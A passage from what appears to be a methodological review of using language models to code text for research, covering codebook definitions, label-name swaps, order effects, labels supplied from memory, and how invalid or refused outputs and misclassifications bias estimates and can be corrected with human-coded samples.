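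They then swapped the definitions of assassination and terrorism. The model's F1 under the new definitions was 0.37 when the examples kept their old labels and 0.74 when the examples were relabeled to match. Anyone who changes a definition should therefore relabel the examples too.

Familiar label names can also affect how a model codes text. On the protest data, Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of "protest" and "rally" but kept the old labels on the examples, and Mistral-7B's F1 was 0.22. Replacing the names with neutral codes raised F1 to 0.48. On the political violence data, the same change raised F1 only from 0.37 to 0.40, perhaps because names like "terrorism" had less influence there than the examples.

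### Better codebooks and unstable answers

Small models can benefit a good deal from a codebook, as He and colleagues found when they tested Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,033 examples. Mean macro-F1 was 0.457 when the prompt gave only label names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with a fuller codebook that added examples and rules for hard cases. One such rule is that peacekeepers sent to help count as AID, not MOBILIZE. All four models did best with the fullest version.

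The models could also match texts to definitions when the categories had neutral codes instead of informative names. On a subset of 312 texts, weighted F1 was 0.57 with the short codebook and 0.52 with the fuller one. It was only 0.15 with a prompt that gave one coded example per category and no full definitions.

But reversing the order of the entries in the fuller codebook changed 21.2% of the answers on the same 312 texts, or about 66 answers per model. Accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%, a net gain of about two correct answers per model. A researcher who compared only the accuracy figures would miss these changes and conclude that order doesn't matter. With the short codebook, reversing the order changed 25.5% of the answers.

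A researcher can easily check for this problem by coding a few hundred texts with the codebook entries in two different orders and reading the texts whose labels differ. The check requires no human labels, and the disagreements may also reveal categories with unclear definitions.

The fuller codebook scored 0.08 with swapped names, compared with 0.52 for the same definitions with neutral codes. He and colleagues warn against concluding that the familiar names overrode the definitions, because some of the original names stayed in the prompt. The instruction still included the rule that a "protest to request" is PROTEST, and the sample answers at the end still used the original labels. A model that answered PROTEST for the hunger strike would break the swapped entry but arguably obey the instruction above it.

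The November audit may have a milder form of this problem. In Halterman and Keith's published political violence codebook, the entry for assassination explains one example with "This is an ASSASSINATION". Mishra and colleagues left the examples unchanged when they moved the entries, so if they used that wording, the old name would have stayed next to the new one.

### Do larger models follow definitions better?

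Mishra and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the audit, with 200 texts per dataset and one rearrangement, on models including Llama-3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Outcome | Protests | Political violence | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the new definition | 28.0% / 24.5% | 18.0% / 24.5% | 7.0% / 0.0% |
| Kept the original label | 45.5% / 57.0% | 32.5% / 45.0% | 31.5% / 49.5% |
| Gave another permitted label | 26.5% / 18.5% | 49.0% / 30.5% | 61.0% / 50.5% |
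| Invalid output | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.5% / 0.0% | 0.5% / 0.0% |

*Llama-3-8B / Llama 3.3 70B.*

The 70-billion-parameter model gave no invalid outputs, but it followed the new definitions in under a quarter of cases on two datasets and never on manifestos. It kept the original label more often than the smaller model did on all three datasets. Greater ability seems to have helped it find the label that human coders had chosen, even when the codebook in the prompt required a different one. The two models come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

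Llama 3.3 70B, the larger model, did much better when only the definitions of assassination and terrorism were swapped. With no coded examples in the prompt, its F1 under the new definitions was 0.55. These two categories cover about 51% of the reports, so a model that got all of them wrong could not score above 0.49. Llama must therefore have used the swapped names for some of these reports. Mistral-7B scored 0.26, about what one would expect if it had ignored the swap.

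*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on toxic comments, from Mistral-7B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Instead of swapping names, it made a more realistic change and gave the models a definition from a different dataset. For example, hate speech requires an attack on an identity group, while toxicity in online games covers any disruptive behavior. An insult such as "you are awful at this" counts only under the second definition.

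The models did respond to these definitions. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the models labeled less text as toxic under narrower definitions and more under broader ones.

Even so, the right definition often failed to correct a mistake. The models first coded the comments with only the name of the task. Adding the correct definition, coded examples or an automatically improved prompt fixed 34.8% of their errors. In a yes-or-no task, flipping a coin would fix half of the errors, but it would also spoil half of the correct answers. Some of the remaining errors may be the human coders' own, which no definition would fix. Errors the models made with high confidence were especially persistent.

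The models' stated confidence was about the same whether the definition was right or wrong for the dataset, so a researcher can't use confidence scores to find out which definition a model is applying. Similar confidence isn't necessarily a failure to follow instructions, since a model that applies the supplied definition correctly has good reason to be confident even when that definition is wrong for the dataset.

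Casanova and colleagues propose a check that needs no coded texts. The researcher asks a model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measures how close the explanation is to the codebook's definition. Across 54 pairs of models and datasets, accuracy tended to be higher when the explanation was closer to the definition, with a correlation of 0.41 after controlling for the dataset. The check can therefore help researchers choose between models, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace validation.

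None of the name-swapping tests here included a frontier model, so they don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 would follow a swapped codebook.

### Labels supplied from memory

Frontier models can also break a codebook's rules by using facts that are not in the text. Suppose the codebook asks for the occupation stated or implied in the text, and the text mentions that a person with a film star's name has joined a choir. The correct label is "cannot determine". "Actor" would be true of the star, but nothing in the text supports it.

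In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna with the names of 995 public figures. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and inserted either a famous name or a similar name that no well-known person has. Some texts contradicted what the models had learned about the famous person, such as by describing the person as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. No model gave the remembered label for these texts.

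The problem appeared when the text didn't give the information to be coded. GPT-5.6 Luna was more likely to fill in a celebrity's occupation (by 17.0 percentage points), age (14.9 points) and country (6.8 points) when the text used the famous name instead of an invented one. This happened only for people Luna recognized. Wang and Song report these effects only for Luna, but famous names also affected Gemini on another task. When a job applicant's profile contained little information, a famous name raised Gemini's rating of the applicant's leadership by 0.28 points out of 10, and Luna's by 0.22.

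Ordinary validation would miss most of these labels, because 98.6% of them were true of the celebrity. Human coders who recognize the name might make the same mistake. In real data, the person in the text is often the celebrity, which would make the problem harder to notice.

Instructions that discouraged "cannot determine" led to even more unsupported labels. Luna's rate of unsupported labels rose by 12.4 points when the prompt promised a bonus for every specific answer, and by 8.7 points when it warned that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project.

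Two remedies removed the effect entirely but made the coding of gender somewhat worse. One told the model that the person in the text may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. The other replaced the name with "[PERSON]". Replacing the name is the better choice for texts that are about celebrities, because the reminder would be false.

### Are swapped labels a fair test?

No researcher would define protest and then label it MOBILIZE. A human coder who received this codebook might suspect a printing error, and would probably sometimes use the label's usual meaning instead. He et al. didn't give their changed codebooks to human coders, so there is no human score to compare with the models'. The swap is also a narrower test than most projects need. As Mishra et al. point out, it moves names between existing categories and doesn't test whether a model can learn a new boundary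 between them.

The main reply is that names and definitions have to disagree before anyone can tell which one the model used. Mishra and colleagues present their audit as a diagnostic test, not as a sensible way to design a codebook. Models also have trouble with the milder tests. Reversing the order of the entries doesn't contradict anyone's idea of what a protest is, but it still changed a fifth of the answers.

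Names also mislead in real projects. Halterman and Keith give the example of Australia's Liberal Party, which is center-right and opposes labor unions. A model that codes a pro-union statement as "liberal" is using the American sense of the word, which is wrong if the codebook means the party. Definitions of protest also vary. The Crowd Counting Consortium includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO excludes them. In a later paper, *What is a protest anyway?* (2026), Halterman and Keith argue that defining such concepts is still a first-order concern now that language models do the coding.

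The reply justifies the test, but the failure rates don't apply to ordinary coding. If a label's name and definition agree for 95% of the texts, a model that relies entirely on the name will miscode the other 5%, far less than the audit's figures suggest. However, those 5% are the cases the researcher wrote the definition for, and they may be concentrated in one country, party or type of event.

A fairer test would use texts on which two real definitions disagree. A researcher could collect a few dozen reports of rallies held in support of a politician and have the model code each one twice, first with the Crowd Counting Consortium's definition of protest and then with CAMEO's. If the model follows the definitions, it should label nearly all the reports as protests under the first definition but not under the second.

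## How do unusable outputs change a study's findings?

When a coding run leaves some texts unlabeled, the researcher has to decide how to handle them before starting the analysis. The usual choices are to drop the texts, count the outputs as wrong, put them all in a default category, or have a person code them. Some studies use more than one rule. He et al. counted unreadable outputs as errors on their main dataset, which has 15 categories, but recorded them as "Conflict" on a second dataset with only two categories. Readers need to know the rule to interpret the results, and stating it is an item on a reporting checklist reproduced in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026).

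### One set of outputs, four accuracy figures

Suppose a model codes 1,000 texts, returns valid labels for 850 of them, and gets 765 right.

| Treatment of the 150 invalid outputs | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 765 / 850 | 90.0% |
| Count them as wrong | 765 / 1,000 | 76.5% |
| Assign a default category that happens to fit 60 of them | 825 / 1,000 | 82.5% |
| Have a person code them, without error | 915 / 1,000 | 91.5% |

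The 90% is the model's accuracy on the labels it returned, the 76.5% is the share of all texts it labelled correctly, and the 91.5% is the combined accuracy of the model and the person. Assigning unusable outputs to a default category is the hardest option to justify, because it gives the model credit for answers it never gave. On the second dataset of He and colleagues, an unreadable output counted as correct whenever the right answer was "Conflict".

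The rule for handling invalid outputs can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose the model above is a large commercial one that often refuses, and a small model returns 990 valid labels, of which 842 are right. The large model is more accurate (90% to 85%) if the researcher drops invalid outputs, but less accurate (76.5% to 84.2%) if the researcher counts them as wrong.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) had models infer the race of 17,998 North Carolina voters from their names. This is not text coding, but the voters had reported their own race, so the right answer is known even where a model gave none. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct for 89.3% of the voters it labeled, compared with 73.5% for Qwen2.5-7B running on a laptop. But Haiku labeled only half of the voters, so across all of them it was correct for 45.1%, compared with 70.3% for Qwen. Most of Haiku's missing labels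 did not violate the instructions, since the prompt allowed the answer "Unknown".

Haiku's 89.3% accuracy is also inflated because the names it labeled were easier than average. Pyethnicity, an older program trained on voter files, was right about 78.5% of all voters but 90.0% of the 9,088 voters that both tools labeled, slightly above Haiku's 89.3%. Researchers who compare models with different failure rates should therefore report accuracy on the texts that all the models labeled, as well as on the full set.

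Which of two prompts performs better can also depend on whether unusable outputs are counted. In a test on 200 names, telling Haiku that the labels were for aggregate research raised the share it labeled from 50% to 82%, but its accuracy on those labels fell from 80% to 61%. The share of all 200 names that it labeled correctly still rose from about 40% to 50%.

### What dropping failures does to a percentage

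Many studies estimate how common something is, and for these, which texts a model fails to label matters more than how many. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 comments, of which 3,000 are toxic. A model might fail on 20% of the toxic comments, perhaps because slurs trigger refusals, and on 2% of the others. To isolate the effect of these failures, this example assumes that every label the model returns is correct.

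| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| No usable label | 600 | 140 | 740 |
| Labeled | 2,400 | 6,860 | 9,260 |

If the researcher drops the failures, the toxic share is 2,400 / 9,260, or 25.9%, instead of 30%. The estimate is about 4 points too low even though the model labeled 92.6% of the comments and every label it gave was correct.

The researcher doesn't know how many of the 740 failures are toxic, but the toxic share must lie between 24.0%, if none are, and 31.4%, if all are. These bounds require no assumption about why the model failed. They are also the shares the researcher would get by coding all failures as non-toxic or as toxic by default.

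The distance between the bounds always equals the failure rate, here 7.4 points. In Hilbig's benchmark, where about one output in 1,600 was unusable, the bounds would be less than a tenth of a point apart, and the researcher could ignore the problem. For the batch task on which GPT-5.5 lost 68% of the texts, the bounds would be 68 points apart, too wide to be of almost any use.

Hand-coding a sample of the failures narrows the bounds with little work. If a person codes 100 of the 740 failures, chosen at random, about 81 will be toxic. Applying that share to all 740 brings the estimate back to 30%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points.

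### Missing at random, and not at random

Statisticians call labels "missing at random" if, among texts with all the same recorded characteristics, the chance that a label is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. Otherwise, the labels are "missing not at random". Labels can be missing at random even when they are missing far more often for some kinds of text than for others. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) uses a strict version of the definition, which must hold for every possible pattern of missing labels. Under that version, researchers can justifiably expect an estimate to approach the truth as the data grow.

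Suppose the model runs out of tokens on half of the long comments, and toxic and non-toxic ones fail equally often. There are 2,000 long comments, 10% of them toxic, and 8,000 short ones, 35% of them toxic, so the true toxic share is 30%. Dropping the failures gives 32.2%, because too few long comments remain. But the researcher knows the length of every comment, and can recover the 30% by calculating the toxic share separately for long and short comments and weighting each by its original number.

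Such weighting doesn't work in the earlier example, where the model failed because the comments were toxic and the researcher had recorded nothing else about them. Mathur, Seaman and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating conditional means under missingness-not-at-random with incomplete auxiliary variables*, warn that estimators built for data missing at random can fail in this situation. Extra variables sometimes help, provided they are complete. Text researchers are better placed than most because they still have the text when a label is missing, so they can, for instance, count the slurs in every comment. If slurs trigger the refusals, then among comments with the same number of slurs, whether a label is missing may no longer depend on toxicity.

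### Comparisons between groups

Failures can also make two groups look different when they aren't. Suppose 30% of the comments on each of two platforms are toxic, but users of platform B insult each other in milder words. The model then fails on fewer of platform B's toxic comments, which could make that platform look more toxic.

| | True share | Failures on toxic comments | Share after dropping failures | Bounds |
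|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 30% | 20% | 25.9% | 24.0–31.4% |
| Platform B | 30% | 5% | 29.4% | 28.5–31.4% |

*Each platform has 10,000 comments, and the model fails on 2% of the comments that are not toxic.*

With this many comments, the 3.4-point difference would be highly significant in a standard test. But the bounds overlap, so the researcher can't conclude from the labels that there is a difference.

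Some comparisons stay accurate when unusable outputs are dropped. If a model failed on 20% of toxic comments and 2% of other comments on each of two platforms, dropping the failures would multiply the odds of toxicity on both by the same factor (0.80 / 0.98). That factor cancels in the odds ratio, which a logistic regression estimates. The difference in percentage points would still be wrong if the platforms' true rates of toxicity differed.

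Pipal and colleagues measured this kind of bias on real outcomes. In their sample, White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Haiku's labels put the gap at 10.3 years. Because the true race of every voter was known, they could split the 6.0-year error exactly:

total error = error from wrong labels + error from missing labels

The missing labels accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 years. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, while its outright refusals were for younger ones. Because the two kinds of failure shifted the result in different directions, there is good reason to count them separately.

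Filling in Haiku's missing labels with pyethnicity's almost eliminated the error in the age gap, but it increased the error in another estimate. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 52.9 points. Haiku's labels alone understated it by 19.1 points, and the combined labels understated it by 26.2.

Unequal failure rates also occur in experiments on the models themselves. *AMEL* (2026) tested whether earlier judgments in a conversation sway a model's next yes-or-no answer. It dropped 7.1% of the outputs as unreadable, mostly long conditional answers from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6. Because it dropped 9.7% of outputs when there was no earlier conversation and 6.3% to 7.4% when there was one, the exclusions could have distorted the comparison. The main conclusions held when the analysis left out Opus, which produced most of the unreadable outputs.

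### How often do model labels lead to the wrong conclusion?

Most errors in current data are labels that are valid but wrong, and these can do more damage than missing labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* measured this damage on 37 annotation tasks, using 18 models and 13 million labels. It tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, it ran one logistic regression on the human labels and another on a model's labels, then checked whether the two results agreed at the usual 5% significance level.

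| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random choice | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

*False differences are a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed none. Missed and reversed differences are shares of the rest. The overall risk gives the two groups of hypotheses equal weight.*

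Conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and half the time with the smallest, which did hardly better than random labels. Larger models did better mainly because they missed or reversed fewer differences. GPT-4o found differences that didn't exist as often as the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Conclusions were wrong most often when results were close to the significance threshold, where the error rate was nearly 70%.

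Models can miss differences between communities because classification errors make those differences look smaller. Suppose a model misses 31.6% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 23.9% of the others, as Zephyr did in Kotte's study. If 10% of tweets in one community and 70% in another are hateful, the model would report about 28% and 55%. The 60-point gap would shrink to 27 points, and a small gap could easily disappear.

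These figures provide very little evidence about unusable outputs, because the study excluded every combination of model, task and prompt in which more than 1% of outputs were invalid. The 31% and 50% reflect annotation error in general, nearly all of it from valid labels. According to the study, the exclusion may understate the risk for models that follow instructions poorly.

However, the exclusion also removed bad prompts, which caused failures even in good models. When the task was to judge whether tweets were relevant to content moderation, GPT-4o's average failure rate was 28.6%, and several models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters had almost the same rate. Since 28.6% is two sevenths and the task had seven prompts, two of the prompts probably failed on nearly every tweet with all of these models. A researcher would notice that at once and rewrite the prompts, so excluding such cases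 seems reasonable.

The study is also limited because it treats the human labels as correct and its strongest model, GPT-4o, is well behind those of 2026. Newer models may do better, although Llama gained only 5 points from 8 to 70 billion parameters.

### Correcting results with human labels

Researchers can correct for both wrong and missing labels if people code a random sample of the texts. One method, design-based supervised learning, comes from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). In its simplest form, each text in the sample gets a corrected value:

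corrected value = model's value + (human label − model's value) / chance of being in the sample

Texts outside the sample keep the model's value. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, toxic comments are coded 1 and others 0, and each of the 740 failures gets a provisional 0. The model's values then add up to 2,400. People code a random 500 comments, so each comment has a 5% chance of selection. About 30 of the 500 will be toxic comments that the model failed to label. Each of these gets a corrected value of 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.05, or 20, because it represents 20 similar comments. Together they add 600, raising the total to 3,000, or 30% of the comments.

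The correction works only if the failures stay in the sample. Suppose the researcher deletes the 740 failures and then draws 500 comments from the remaining 9,260. The human labels will match the model's on all 500, so the model will seem to make no errors, the correction will be zero, and the estimate will stay at 25.9%.

A researcher who hand-codes only the texts with unusable outputs will miss any errors among the valid labels. The hand-coded sample can include a larger share of the texts with unusable outputs, as long as every text has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

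In this example, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points, compared with 4 points for the 500 human labels alone. The full method does better by replacing the model's raw value with a prediction fitted to the human-coded sample. "No usable label" can be one of the predictors, since 81% of the failures here are toxic. Similarly, in work on voters' names, Pipal and colleagues found that adding Haiku's answers to a standard estimate based on surname and address made it more accurate, even though half the answers were missing, because whether and how Haiku declined was related to race. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* demonstrates two packages for such corrections, ppi_py and dsl.

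Correction helps less when the model's labels are poor. *Large Language Model Hacking* found that correction brought false differences down close to the intended 5% in some cases, but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. A researcher who can afford that many should compare the corrected result with the result from human labels alone.

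### What the correction can't repair

Errors by the human coders carry over into the corrected result. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes a second layer of correction, which depends on an expert being right. Ordinary coders label the random sample, and the expert labels a random part of it, chosen so that items the coders disagree on are more likely to be included. When the coders' labels were informative, this reduced the typical error in the paper's tests by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

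The correction also applies to the overall estimate, not to individual texts. A corrected value of 20 doesn't measure how toxic a comment is, so a researcher who needs to know which comments are toxic still has to label them. The original method covers studies where the label is the outcome of a regression and all the texts are available from the start. Posts collected the following year, when people may write differently, would need a new sample.

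In simulations, Halterman and Keith found that neither a more accurate model nor a later correction alone could remove the bias caused by a badly defined category. If the codebook has no rule for whether a labor strike counts as a protest, the human coders have to guess too, and the correction moves the estimate toward their guesses.
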